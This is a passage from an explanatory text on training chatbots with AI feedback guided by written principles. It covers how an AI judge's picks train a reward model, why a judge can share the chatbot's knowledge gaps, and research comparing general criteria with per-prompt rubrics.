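2. An AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a reward model, and the rest of the process works like RLHF.

In the original version, AI feedback replaced human feedback only for harmlessness, and the chatbot still learned to be helpful from human comparisons. The method spares annotators from reading a lot of harmful text. The developer's aims are also easier to inspect in a set of principles than in thousands of individual choices, although somebody still has to choose the principles.

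A general principle such as "Choose the safer answer" helps an AI judge only if the judge already has the relevant knowledge, such as that aspirin can harm a feverish child. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot is likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge.

Gunjal and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence of this limit. Applying one fixed list of general criteria to every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt, because the list missed what the particular question required. Their list was much simpler than a constitution, and the judge was a small model from 2024. A leading model in 2026 wouldn't need a rubric to catch the aspirin point, so general principles now work in more cases than they did. Where the judge lacks knowledge of the subject, the developer still needs an expert or an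 automatic check.
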